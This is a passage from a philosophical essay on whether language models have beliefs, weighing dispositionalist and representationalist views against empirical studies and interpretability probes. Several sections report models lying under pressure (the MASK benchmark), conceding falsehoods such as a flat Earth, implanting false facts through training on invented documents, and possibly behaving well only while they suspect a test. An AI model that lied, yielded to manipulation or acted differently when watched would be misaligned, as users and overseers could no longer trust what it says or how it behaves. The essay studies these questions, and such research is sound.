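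He expects everyday usage to settle the question for robots that share people's homes and streets. A family will want to know whether the nursing robot knows where the pills are, because that determines whether it goes straight to the drawer or has to search. People will likewise ask whether a delivery robot realises that a pavement is closed. Because the asterisk is hard to pronounce, they will leave it off, and eventually "the robot believes it" will seem literally true. If this prediction about the word comes true, "belief" will have changed its meaning, and people who want to ask about a robot's experience will need another word.

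### Whether a chatbot's dispositions are stable enough

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal states that represent the world, but they are much less sure that the models have beliefs. Nearly every theory of belief also requires some dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein see two reasons to doubt that chatbots have the right ones.

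One objection to attributing beliefs and desires to a chatbot is that it can only write. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that some models already control robot arms, and that a person who could act only by writing could obviously still have beliefs and desires. Text also allows strategic behavior. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 study in which a version of ChatGPT that had already played the responder tended to make more generous offers when it later played the proposer.

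Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They break a large task into parts, write a plan, edit several files, run tests and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the fault is in a particular file and wants the tests to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications: the user supplies the agent's goals, many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and training and prompts may leave an agent with competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The first two seem like weak objections to attributing beliefs. An employee's goals at work often come from a manager, and a person with severe amnesia still believes things during a conversation. The third is more serious, because Stalnaker defines beliefs by the desires they help satisfy.

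The other reason, which they consider potentially the most serious, is that small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change what a model does. They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that the one playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another wrote yesterday. A stability requirement would then be easier to satisfy, since each agent would have to be consistent only within one conversation. But the manganese answer would still fail it, because that answer contradicted itself within a few lines.

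Alternatively, the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it doesn't always say what it believes. Unstable answers would then be a sign of lying. But an interpreter could explain away any inconsistency this way, so this reply needs independent evidence of what the model believes when it has no reason to please anyone. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and call for more tests of how stable models' strategies are when the prompt changes.

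### A Valentine's Day party in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the case is much stronger for language agents. Their main example is a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent began with a short written backstory. As the agent moved around the town, the program recorded its observations as sentences in a "memory stream". The stream soon grew long, so the language model scored memories for importance and picked out the relevant ones. It also drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for each day, which it could revise if something unexpected happened.

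One agent's backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their suggestions into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that little would connect these conversations without the goal of the party. They identify believing that p with having a sentence in the memory stream that states p, and desiring p with having one that states that the agent desires p.

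The definitions of Stalnaker and Marcus apply easily to this agent. Suppose its memory stream records that a neighbour wants dancing at the party, and it starts looking for music. Doing so would tend to satisfy its desire for a successful party if the neighbour did want dancing, as Stalnaker requires, and the agent is acting as if she did, as Marcus requires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that both interpretationism and every viable version of dispositionalism that leaves out conscious experience imply that language agents have beliefs.

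The agent's dispositions depend on both the sentences in its memory stream and the process that retrieves them. If the model scored the neighbour's wish as unimportant and never retrieved it, the agent would plan a party without music and, if asked, might say it had no idea what she wanted. A dispositionalist should therefore say that the agent believes a stored sentence only if it is disposed to act and speak accordingly, and that some sentences in the memory stream are not beliefs.

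The conclusion also depends on the definitions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on Stalnaker's or Marcus's view, even a simple program that learns by reward could have beliefs if it responded to changes around it in ways that served its goals. Searle could object to this as he did to attributing beliefs to thermostats. But the case for attributing beliefs is much stronger for the agent in Smallville than for a thermostat, because the agent combines one stored sentence with many others and uses it in both conversation and planning.

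### From answering a question to having a mind

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reach a stronger conclusion without relying on any theory of belief. Millière and Buckner (2026) summarise their argument in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. People are normally reliable at recognising when somebody has answered a question, and they constantly say, and mean literally, that a chatbot has answered one. This gives them good initial reason to think that it has. Answering a question makes sense as an action only if the answerer has suitable beliefs and intentions. So whatever justifies people in saying that chatbots answer questions also justifies them in saying that chatbots have beliefs.

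An advantage of this argument is that it doesn't depend on philosophers agreeing about belief. Its weakness is that a machine can "answer" a question without believing anything. A departures board answers the question of when the next train leaves, and a shopkeeper can say that the cash register told her the total. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a chatbot, unlike the board, handles follow-up questions, corrections and requests for reasons. This is a good reply, but it relies on the same wide pattern of dispositions that Schwitzgebel's conditions describe, and experimenters can check how far that pattern extends.

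### The same answer again, and under pressure

The easiest thing to test is whether a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) asked four models moral and subjective questions, six times each, and required them to take a side. It scored the spread of answers from 0, if they were all the same, to about 1.10, if they were evenly split among the two sides and refusal. All four models were generally consistent. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash varied least, and OpenAI's o3 varied most. The questions had no agreed answers, so factual knowledge alone could not explain this consistency. But the test was mild, because the prompt was identical each time and gave the models no reason to change their answers.

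*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models contradict their own beliefs when they have a reason to. Each of its 1,500 examples is built around a factual claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement. In separate conversations, the researchers ask neutrally about the same fact three times, with two further indirect questions if the answer is a simple yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat those answers as the model's belief. If not, they record that the model has no belief on the matter. They count the model as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and as inaccurate if the belief itself is false.

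They tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or earlier. Among the ten models whose lying rates they list, the rate ranged from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. No leading model was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases, since many avoided the question instead of lying. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (a correlation of −0.60).

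Ren and colleagues compared the models' statements under pressure with their neutral answers and found that the instability often followed a pattern, in which a model reverted to the same answer once the pressure was gone. The statements under pressure alone might have suggested that the models had no stable views. The comparison therefore provides the independent evidence that Goldstein and Levinstein's second reply needed. It is less clear that the models were lying, because the examples include an intention to mislead and the test doesn't check whether the model has one. A press officer who drafts a false statement because her employer asked for it might deny that she was lying, but she would still believe that the statement was false. The case for attributing beliefs to the models therefore doesn't depend on whether they were lying.

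Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, used a different kind of pressure to test whether models protect the beliefs on which many others depend, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 or that the Earth is round. In a single 20-turn conversation, the user tried 20 different ways to get the model to give up such a claim. Some were personal appeals, such as asking the model to take a risk and trust the user. Others were sceptical arguments, such as the argument that a model's confidence is only a by-product of its training data. None included evidence that the claim was false, so the dialogue directly tests Schwitzgebel's fifth condition.

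Every model that Sokol and colleagues tested in October 2025 eventually endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement, typically within three to eight turns. DeepSeek's V3.2 agreed that the Earth was flat after the user appealed to it to be vulnerable. In February 2026 several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted personal appeals that had worked a few months earlier and pointed out the contradictions the user was trying to create. The supplement to an earlier version of the study described these models as resisting in all five subject areas, but the October 2026 version reports that even they eventually gave way to the philosophical arguments. They conceded an abstract point about how they had acquired their confidence, then applied that concession to the shape of the Earth.

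The study's way of counting failures may make them look more common than they are. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times, and counted a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in any of the five runs. If a model had only a 1% chance of giving way at each turn, independently of the others, it would have about a 63% chance of giving way at least once over five runs of 20 turns each. A dispositionalist distinguishes a model that gives way once in a hundred turns from one that gives way every time, since Schwitzgebel asks only that a model rarely deny what it believes*.

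A model that agrees the Earth is flat may also be humouring the user. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to answer hypothetically and left out openly hypothetical replies, but they acknowledge that a model might be playing along without saying so. Asking about the Earth in a fresh conversation, as Ren and colleagues did, would not show whether it was, because a new conversation removes everything that might have changed the model's view. It would be better to ask the same model, later in the same conversation, to plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago.

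The most telling result is that no model took the obvious way out, which was to admit that it could not answer the argument and go on believing that 2 + 2 = 4. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treat such claims as positions to defend with reasons, and drop them when they run out of reasons. That is a strange way to treat arithmetic, but it is not a sign that they have no beliefs. A person who gave up any belief she could not defend in argument would be very unusual and rather easy to deceive, but she would still have beliefs.

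### From a fact to its consequences

Schwitzgebel's second and fourth conditions require a model to use what it believes*. This is hard to test with familiar facts, because the training data probably states most of their consequences too. Researchers therefore implant a false fact that nobody has written about and test how widely it affects the model's other answers.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to a rival league in 2022. Others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. They compared three methods. The first put a persuasive description of the false fact in the prompt. The second altered the part of the network that seemed to store the original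 fact. The third trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the false fact were true.

One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether this fact affected the model's answers on related topics, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. None of these requests mentioned the temperature for cakes, but each has a somewhat different answer if it is 450°F. Prompting and training on documents both worked well on these tests, except with the absurd facts. Altering the network directly worked badly, often changing only one consequence of the fact.

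The methods gave different results when Slocum and colleagues challenged the model. They told it that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the implanted fact for four turns. A model that had got the fact from its prompt often abandoned it, while one that had learned it from documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Giving the document-trained model more time to think made almost no difference. When they told an ordinary model to pretend that the fact was true, it answered direct questions well but dropped the pretence when told to examine its own reasoning. Robustness under challenge therefore helps to distinguish believing a fact from pretending to believe it.

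Another of their experiments kept the number of documents the same but made them less varied, in the extreme case using only paraphrases of one description. The model still answered direct questions about the fact almost as well, but it was much worse at applying the fact elsewhere. Repetition was enough to satisfy the first condition for belief*, but the second and fourth required documents that presented the fact in many different settings.

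The absurd facts produced in-between cases of belief. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to find mistakes in a passage that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Schwitzgebel would presumably treat this model as he treats Geraldine and her son's marijuana. On that treatment, we can say the model believes the false law when we want to know how it will do in a physics exam, but not when we want to use it as a proofreader.

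Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any false fact placed in a labelled part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a statement of the fact it was about. They then tested the model on facts that were not in its training data. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. On simple questions, the rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. The rate was lower for facts from other datasets, and the trained model abandoned its facts under pressure more readily than models trained on one fact each.

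The 9% needs careful reading because the untrained model often went along with the false fact but nearly always said where it came from. In a person, citing the source would not be evidence of disbelief. A nurse who says "According to the handover notes, the pills are in the second drawer" usually believes that they are. Sutradhar and Roger measured whether the model treats the fact as something it simply knows, which is a stricter standard than Schwitzgebel's conditions.

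Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing its source, and the rate rose further. They warn that this makes their measure harder to trust, since they had trained the model directly to do well on it. This matters even if having the dispositions is all there is to believing, because the reward covered only part of the pattern. A man who has practised saying that he isn't afraid of dogs has acquired one disposition of a man who isn't afraid, but hearing him say it again reveals nothing about the others. Meeting a dog would be a better test, because he hasn't practised it. Sutradhar and Roger took their main measurements on kinds of questions that they had not used for the reward, and the improvement carried over to some extent.

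### Words and deeds

A belief should also affect behaviour that has no obvious connection with the words used to teach it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a test of this. The researchers trained some models to believe that they were worthless and others that they were worthy, and did the same with other pairs of negative and positive beliefs. Before testing, they matched each pair with the tasks it should affect according to psychological theory. In the first four sets of results, models trained to believe they were worthless were 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than models trained to believe the opposite. For the other pairs of beliefs, the difference was only 3.9 to 7.9 points.

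The comparison between pairs makes this evidence of a particular belief, because the differences would have been about equal if training on any gloomy text had made the models less assertive. Some of the other results do look like a general effect of this kind. Confidence, trust and giving up on hard problems changed according to whether the implanted belief was negative or positive, regardless of its subject. Contrary to expectation, the positive models accepted unfair divisions more often, and conformity did not change. The training therefore seems to have instilled something as specific as a belief in some respects but more like a mood in others.

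A model's words and choices can agree even when nobody has trained it to hold a particular belief. In the strongest result of this kind, Smolin and Wilder used a single number per case to predict most of a capable model's remaining answers, bets and decisions. Agreement doesn't prove that the stated belief guides the choice, since both might follow from something else in the prompt. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a way to check this in a simple grid world, where researchers changed an agent's written reasoning or internal activity and tested whether its next action also changed.

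Models are much worse at predicting their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models say about their own tendencies with what they do. Leading models from three companies were better than smaller ones at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but no better at saying which tendencies were their own, and their reports about themselves were not significantly more accurate. This matters for developers who would like to ask a model what it would do instead of testing it. It has less bearing on whether the model believes ordinary facts, because predicting one's own conduct requires beliefs about oneself. A person can be wrong about how brave she would be in a fire and still have accurate beliefs about fires.

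All of this evidence becomes weaker if a model suspects it is being tested, because, as Sutradhar and Roger note, it might then behave well during the test and badly afterwards. Its answers would show only how it is disposed to behave when it thinks it is being tested.

### Three ways to measure a degree of belief

Many of these experiments treat belief as all or nothing. Researchers commonly use three methods to measure degrees of belief, but Keeling and Street argue that none is reliable. Millière and Buckner summarize that argument.

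One way to measure a model's credence is to ask how confident it is, but the model produces its answer by random sampling. Suppose a researcher asks how sure it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it has a 50% chance of writing "90%", a 30% chance of writing "70%" and a 20% chance of writing "95%". If she asks once, she will get one of these three numbers by chance. She could ask many times and take the average, which would be about 85%, but it is not obvious why the average should be the model's credence when none of the individual reports is.

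Another way to estimate a model's credence is to sample its answer repeatedly, but the results depend on the temperature setting. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives a single-token answer, naming Fincher with probability 0.8 and another director with probability 0.2. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both numbers before scaling them to add up to one, so the probability of Fincher becomes 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Raising it to 2 takes square roots instead and gives about 0.67. The user can therefore move the supposed credence from 0.67 to 0.94 by changing the temperature.

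The remaining method reads token probabilities directly. A token's probability is how likely that piece of text is to come next, whereas a credence is about whether a proposition is true. The token "David" might begin "David Fincher" or "David Lynch", and the model could express the same proposition by starting with "Fincher", "It was" or "The director". Adding up the probabilities of every sentence with the same meaning would be a huge task and still wouldn't give a credence, because a sentence can be likely to come next when many people repeat it, even if it is a well-known mistake. Keeling and Street call the step from tokens to propositions the bridging problem, and doubt that anyone can solve it.

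Smolin and Wilder combine many different answers and choices rather than relying on any one of these methods. Their approach is closer to how Ramsey measured his traveller's credence, and it has the same problem of having to know what the chooser wants.

Credences should also respond correctly to new evidence. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* compared several ways for a model to take such evidence into account. Some came close to Bayes' rule, which describes how a perfectly rational thinker would revise her credences according to probability theory. Others followed a learned shortcut, and often led to better results in later tasks than exact use of the rule. The researchers infer that the models' probabilities fit the world poorly, since applying the correct rule to accurate probabilities should not do worse than a shortcut. A sceptic like Keeling or Street might instead suggest that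 the models were not relying on the numbers the researchers extracted.

### How consistent are people?

Schwitzgebel warns against setting the standard for belief too high, because human believers are far from consistent and often miss obvious inferences. In Jessica's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a comic dialogue on a statistics blog, an audience won't let a speaker attribute beliefs to language models. She objects that the beliefs people report also depend on how someone asks, don't always explain their decisions, and often break the rules of probability.

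People have also failed tests much like those above. In the early 1980s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described to participants an outspoken woman called Linda who cared about social justice. About 85% judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, although she could not be both without being a bank teller. The sociologist Richard LaPiere found a gap between words and deeds when he toured the United States in the early 1930s with a Chinese couple. Only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away, but when he later wrote to ask these businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, over 90% of those that replied said no. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the desk.

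Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s are the closest match to the flat-Earth conversations. He asked people which of three lines was the same length as another, after several actors had all given the same plainly wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time, and about three quarters did so at least once, so most would have failed if Asch had counted people as Sokol and colleagues counted models. But people went along much less often when they could write their answers in private, which suggests that many still believed what they saw.

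Sokol and colleagues did not test their own arguments on people. They predict that people would be more likely than the models to keep the belief while admitting they had lost the argument. They also predict that people who gave it up would do so for varied reasons, whereas the models tended to follow the same path.

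## Whether the inner workings matter

Suppose a language model passed all these tests at least as well as people do. Dispositionalists who leave consciousness out of their definitions would say that it had beliefs. Representationalists would first want to know what was happening inside it, because they hold that believing something requires an inner state that represents it and plays the right causal role. On their view, two systems could behave alike in every possible situation while only one had beliefs.

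### A machine that looks up its replies

The best-known argument that behaviour is not enough comes from the American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was writing about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Before attacking the idea behind the test, Block improved it:

A system has conversational intelligence if and only if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

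He used "intelligence" to mean having any thought or reason at all. He wrote "capacity" because an intelligent person may be paralysed or pretending to be stupid. The definition also avoids the objection that Chisholm and Geach made to behavioural definitions of belief. Someone who wants sympathy can act as if they were in pain when they aren't, but it is hard to see how an unintelligent thing could want to seem intelligent and succeed.

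Block's counterexample is a machine that stores conversations. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing. A team of programmers writes down every one in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth, and so on.

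Nobody could build this machine, because even if the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of ten turns, the programmers would need to write about 10³⁰ replies. But the definition is supposed to cover every possible system, so one counterexample that is possible in principle is enough to refute it.

Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, he credits the programmer who thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block accepts that minds unlike ours can be intelligent, including those of Martians who process information very differently from us. He excludes only certain ways of producing the behaviour.

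Although Block's argument is about intelligence, it applies to belief too, since something that cannot think at all presumably has no beliefs. Yet if the programmers did their job well, the machine would meet all of Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*. It would give consistent answers about manganese, draw the right conclusions from them and stick to them under pressure.

A dispositionalist might say that the dispositions belong to the programmers, as they belong to a technician who steers the pill robot by remote control. Block anticipates this objection by comparing his machine to a two-way radio. A radio gives sensible replies only because someone at the other end hears the questions. The machine's programmers never hear them, and could all be dead before the test begins. The machine therefore has the capacity to reply sensibly itself, and a dispositionalist who wants to exclude it has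 to mention how it produces its replies.

Millière and Buckner argue that language models are not literally machines of this kind, though sceptics sometimes suggest they are. Models memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. This removes one reason to deny that models have beliefs, but it does not show that they have any.

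### Balsa wood

Schwitzgebel, by contrast, holds that a being with only balsa wood inside it would have beliefs if it somehow had all the dispositions of a believer. When we ask about somebody's beliefs, we want to know how they will act, reason and feel, and in this case the balsa wood makes no difference to any of that.

On Schwitzgebel's account, the full pattern of dispositions for a belief includes feelings such as surprise. The balsa-wood being must have these feelings if it has all the dispositions, but few people would attribute feelings to Block's machine. Schwitzgebel could therefore consistently accept the balsa-wood being as a believer and treat the machine as a borderline case at best. Dispositionalists who leave feelings out of the definition cannot distinguish the two cases in this way.

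Block also tells us where the machine's replies come from, whereas nobody has explained how balsa wood could produce sensible behaviour. If we learned that programmers had written the being's every response in advance, many of us would stop thinking of it as a believer. This suggests that people object to the particular way Block's machine works, and not simply to its lack of the right representations, since it contains a vast number of stored sentences. Block admits that he cannot say much about the richer kind of processing that intelligence requires. So his argument shows that some inner workings rule out thought, but not that belief must be an inner representation.

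### Representations as causes

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue for that further claim. They think a belief is a relation to a mental representation that has parts, much as a sentence has words. Someone who thinks that tigers have stripes and that tigers are orange uses the same representation of tigers in both thoughts. Believing, doubting and hoping that tigers are orange are different relations to the same whole representation. On this theory, psychologists have to discover what distinguishes believing from the other relations by studying how people acquire, store and change beliefs.

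Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum first argue that a disposition does not produce behavior on its own. A fragile glass does not break until something hits it, and a disposition to go to the fridge likewise needs some mental event to set it off. A dispositionalist can say that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. If that is a brain state, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that no kind of brain state matches any particular belief. If it is psychological, the obvious candidates are mental representations, and the dispositionalist seems to have conceded the argument.

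They also cite a card-sorting experiment from the 1950s. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs worked faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, although the two piles contain the same cards. Representationalists explain this by saying that the second instruction produces a representation with two negations, which take time to process. A dispositionalist can say that the second group was disposed to sort slowly, but this only describes the result. The experiment is also a problem for Stalnaker, because his theory treats beliefs that are true in all the same worlds as one belief, and any pile that fits one description fits the other.

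Other evidence comes from how people change their minds. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a boring task, turning knobs, and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was fun. Those paid $1 later said they had enjoyed the task more than those paid $20 did. According to the standard explanation, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but lying for $1 conflicted with people's belief that they were good, and they unconsciously resolved the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think such explanations work only if beliefs are things that can act on one another.

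Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory describes Geraldine, whose son smokes marijuana, differently. She may have stored both the belief that he smokes and the belief that he doesn't, in separate "fragments" of memory, so that his bloodshot eyes bring up the first and lunch with a friend brings up the second. Someone who is forgetting a telephone number may still have it stored but find it harder to retrieve. Schwitzgebel asks whether a person who believes there are eight planets also believes there are fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat this as a question for experiment, because people can usually retrieve a stored answer faster than they can work one out. They grant that reaction times alone don't settle it, since an old password can be stored and still take a while to remember.

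In his 2016 blog post *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, Schwitzgebel responds to arguments like these by suggesting a compromise. People may get their dispositions by manipulating representations, in which case the two views need not seriously conflict. Representations would explain how humans manage to believe things, but believing would still consist in having the dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject this compromise, arguing that if representations explain the most important facts about belief, they must be part of what belief is.

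That inference seems too quick. For most of the twentieth century, petrol engines explained nearly everything important about how cars moved, but an electric car is still a car. The card-sorting and knob-turning results are good evidence about how human beliefs work, but they do not show that a Martian or a machine would need the same kind of inner state to have beliefs.

In a reply that concedes less, Schwitzgebel argues that representationalists assume too much about how minds are organised. His *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* raises what he calls the Problem of Causal Specification. Suppose Cynthia gets up to fetch a beer from the fridge. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the kitchen, that there is something cold to drink nearby, and a huge number of similar things. If each belief is a separate representation, then some exact number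 of them made her get up, whether one, two or 37. Schwitzgebel doubts that there is any such number. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could answer that Cynthia stores only a few of these beliefs and infers the others when she needs them. Nobody can yet look inside Cynthia to check this, though researchers can record every number that a language model computes.

### What a probe can find

Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that most theories of representation share. A state must carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information. Researchers test the first condition with probes and the second with interventions. A theory of representation also has to allow the state to be wrong.

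At each layer of its network, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. A probe is a small separate program that tries to predict something from those numbers without seeing the text. To build a probe for truth, researchers:

1. give the model many statements that they know to be true or false, and record its activations for each one;
2. train the probe on most of these records, adjusting it until it separates the true statements from the false ones;
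3. test it on the statements that they held back.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but a simplified example needs only two. In this example, the trained probe adds the two numbers and answers "true" if the total is above zero. The activations for "Paris is in France" are 3 and 1, which add up to 4, so the probe answers "true". For "Paris is in Spain" they are −2 and 1, which add up to −1, so it answers "false". If we plot the pairs on a graph, the direction in which the total rises is the model's supposed truth direction.

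A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the difference with Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a powerful enough probe might have recovered the list of moves from the activations and computed the board from it, even if the model had never represented the board.

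A researcher can test for this with an intervention, changing the activations partway through the computation and then letting it continue. In the two-number example, she could ask whether Paris is in France and then subtract 3 from each number, leaving 0 and −2, which total −2. If the model answers "false", and the same change has the same effect on many other statements, the model was probably using this state to answer. With Othello-GPT, researchers altered the state for a single square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

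The possibility of error is harder to test. If a state represents whatever causes it, it can never be mistaken, as with the pill robot's classifier and the sweets. The usual solution is that a state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to detect. This creates a difficulty for language models, because their initial training selects only for predicting text. One answer, which Millière and Buckner report, is that later training on human preferences also rewards factual accuracy, and so can give the model's states the function of tracking the world.

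Once we have a theory of what a state is supposed to represent, we can look for cases where it misrepresents something. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe reads the model's inner state as "plural", and changing the state to "singular" corrects the verb, that is good evidence that the model misrepresented the subject. Researchers could use a similar method to tell a mistaken answer from a dishonest one. If a model asserts something false and its inner state also represents the claim as true, it has probably made a mistake.

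### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what a probe would have to find before we could call it a belief. They think it makes sense to look inside language models because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs work badly on them. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot spend the money and may not care about it. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and change any part of a model, and start every conversation with it in the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, all of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

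- **Accuracy:** the state marks most claims correctly on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answers.
- **Coherence:** the state gives consistent verdicts on a claim, its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other claims.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read the state in the same way whatever the subject.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

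Early research shows that an accurate probe may not be detecting what a model takes to be true. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that seemed to detect very accurately whether a model took a statement to be true. Their statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing would score about 50%, so some of the probes did worse than chance. They had evidently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original statements. For example, a probe that detected whether "Paris", "capital" and "France" often appear together would do well on the original statements but not on their negations, which contain the same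 words.

Including negations in the probe's training data solves only part of the problem. Researchers need statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are also widely believed and easy to check online. A probe might detect either of these instead of truth. It would then be least reliable on disputed questions, where people most want to know what a model thinks.

Researchers can test whether a model is coherent without knowing the answers themselves. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but a model that is 30% confident that it does should be 70% confident that it doesn't. Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to search for a model's beliefs without labelled examples. Their method proved fragile when Levinstein and Herrmann reworded the statements. A more general problem is that many things besides belief are coherent. For instance,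 the statements that are true in some imaginary world are just as consistent with each other as the statements that are true in this one.

Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity in a 2023 finding by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark that the truth direction for statements about cities could differ from the one for negated statements about cities. But uniformity is mainly a practical requirement, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge, because a model might keep track of truth in several ways. People might fail this standard too. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who are sure that people have beliefs, say that those beliefs correspond to no single neural kind.

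More recent methods go beyond looking for a single direction. In 2025 researchers traced the steps by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku turned particular prompts into answers. Goldstein and Levinstein report that it answered some questions by combining facts it had stored separately, which is evidence of use. They also report that it used many of the same inner features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, which is the kind of sameness across wordings that coherence requires. In 2026 Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. These "activation oracles" also worked on material very unlike their training data, so they could provide a form of uniformity even if there is no single truth direction.

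This is better evidence than the early probes provided, but it is mostly about concepts and how models combine them. Features for Paris, France and capital cities would presumably be active whether a model was reading a true or false statement about them. To find a belief, researchers also need to find what in the model marks the statement as true.

### Chalmers's thought log

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) notes that the concepts of killing and of humans could be active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Identifying the active concepts therefore doesn't show which proposition a system represents. We also need to know the system's attitude toward the proposition, because it matters a great deal whether a system predicts that there will be a war or has a war as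 its goal.

He therefore proposes to look for propositional attitudes inside AI systems, including "generalised" ones that do not require a mind. A thermostat has such attitudes in his sense, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. This lets researchers proceed without first settling whether a model has a mind, much as Schwitzgebel's belief* does.

The long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. A chess program's log might record that the program has the goal of winning, is 80% confident that moving its queen to f8 will win, and therefore has the goal of making that move. A complete log would be impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The log would have to include only active or important attitudes.

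Chalmers reviews several existing methods and finds that each supplies part of what he wants. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues found a layer in one model that was crucial for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They altered the layer so that the model wrote "Rome" instead, and the model then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when a prompt mentioned Rome and asked for the name of its tower, the altered model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower", whereas a person who believed the tower was in Rome normally would.

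In 2024 Jiahai Feng and colleagues used one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to find which name went with which country. With all three, they could read propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activations. Of the methods Chalmers discusses, this comes closest to finding the kind of representation with parts that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe. It works only for kinds of proposition that the researchers have chosen in advance, and only for states that resemble beliefs. To train a probe for goals in the same way, they would need examples of models whose goals they already knew.

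### Reading the inside through behaviour

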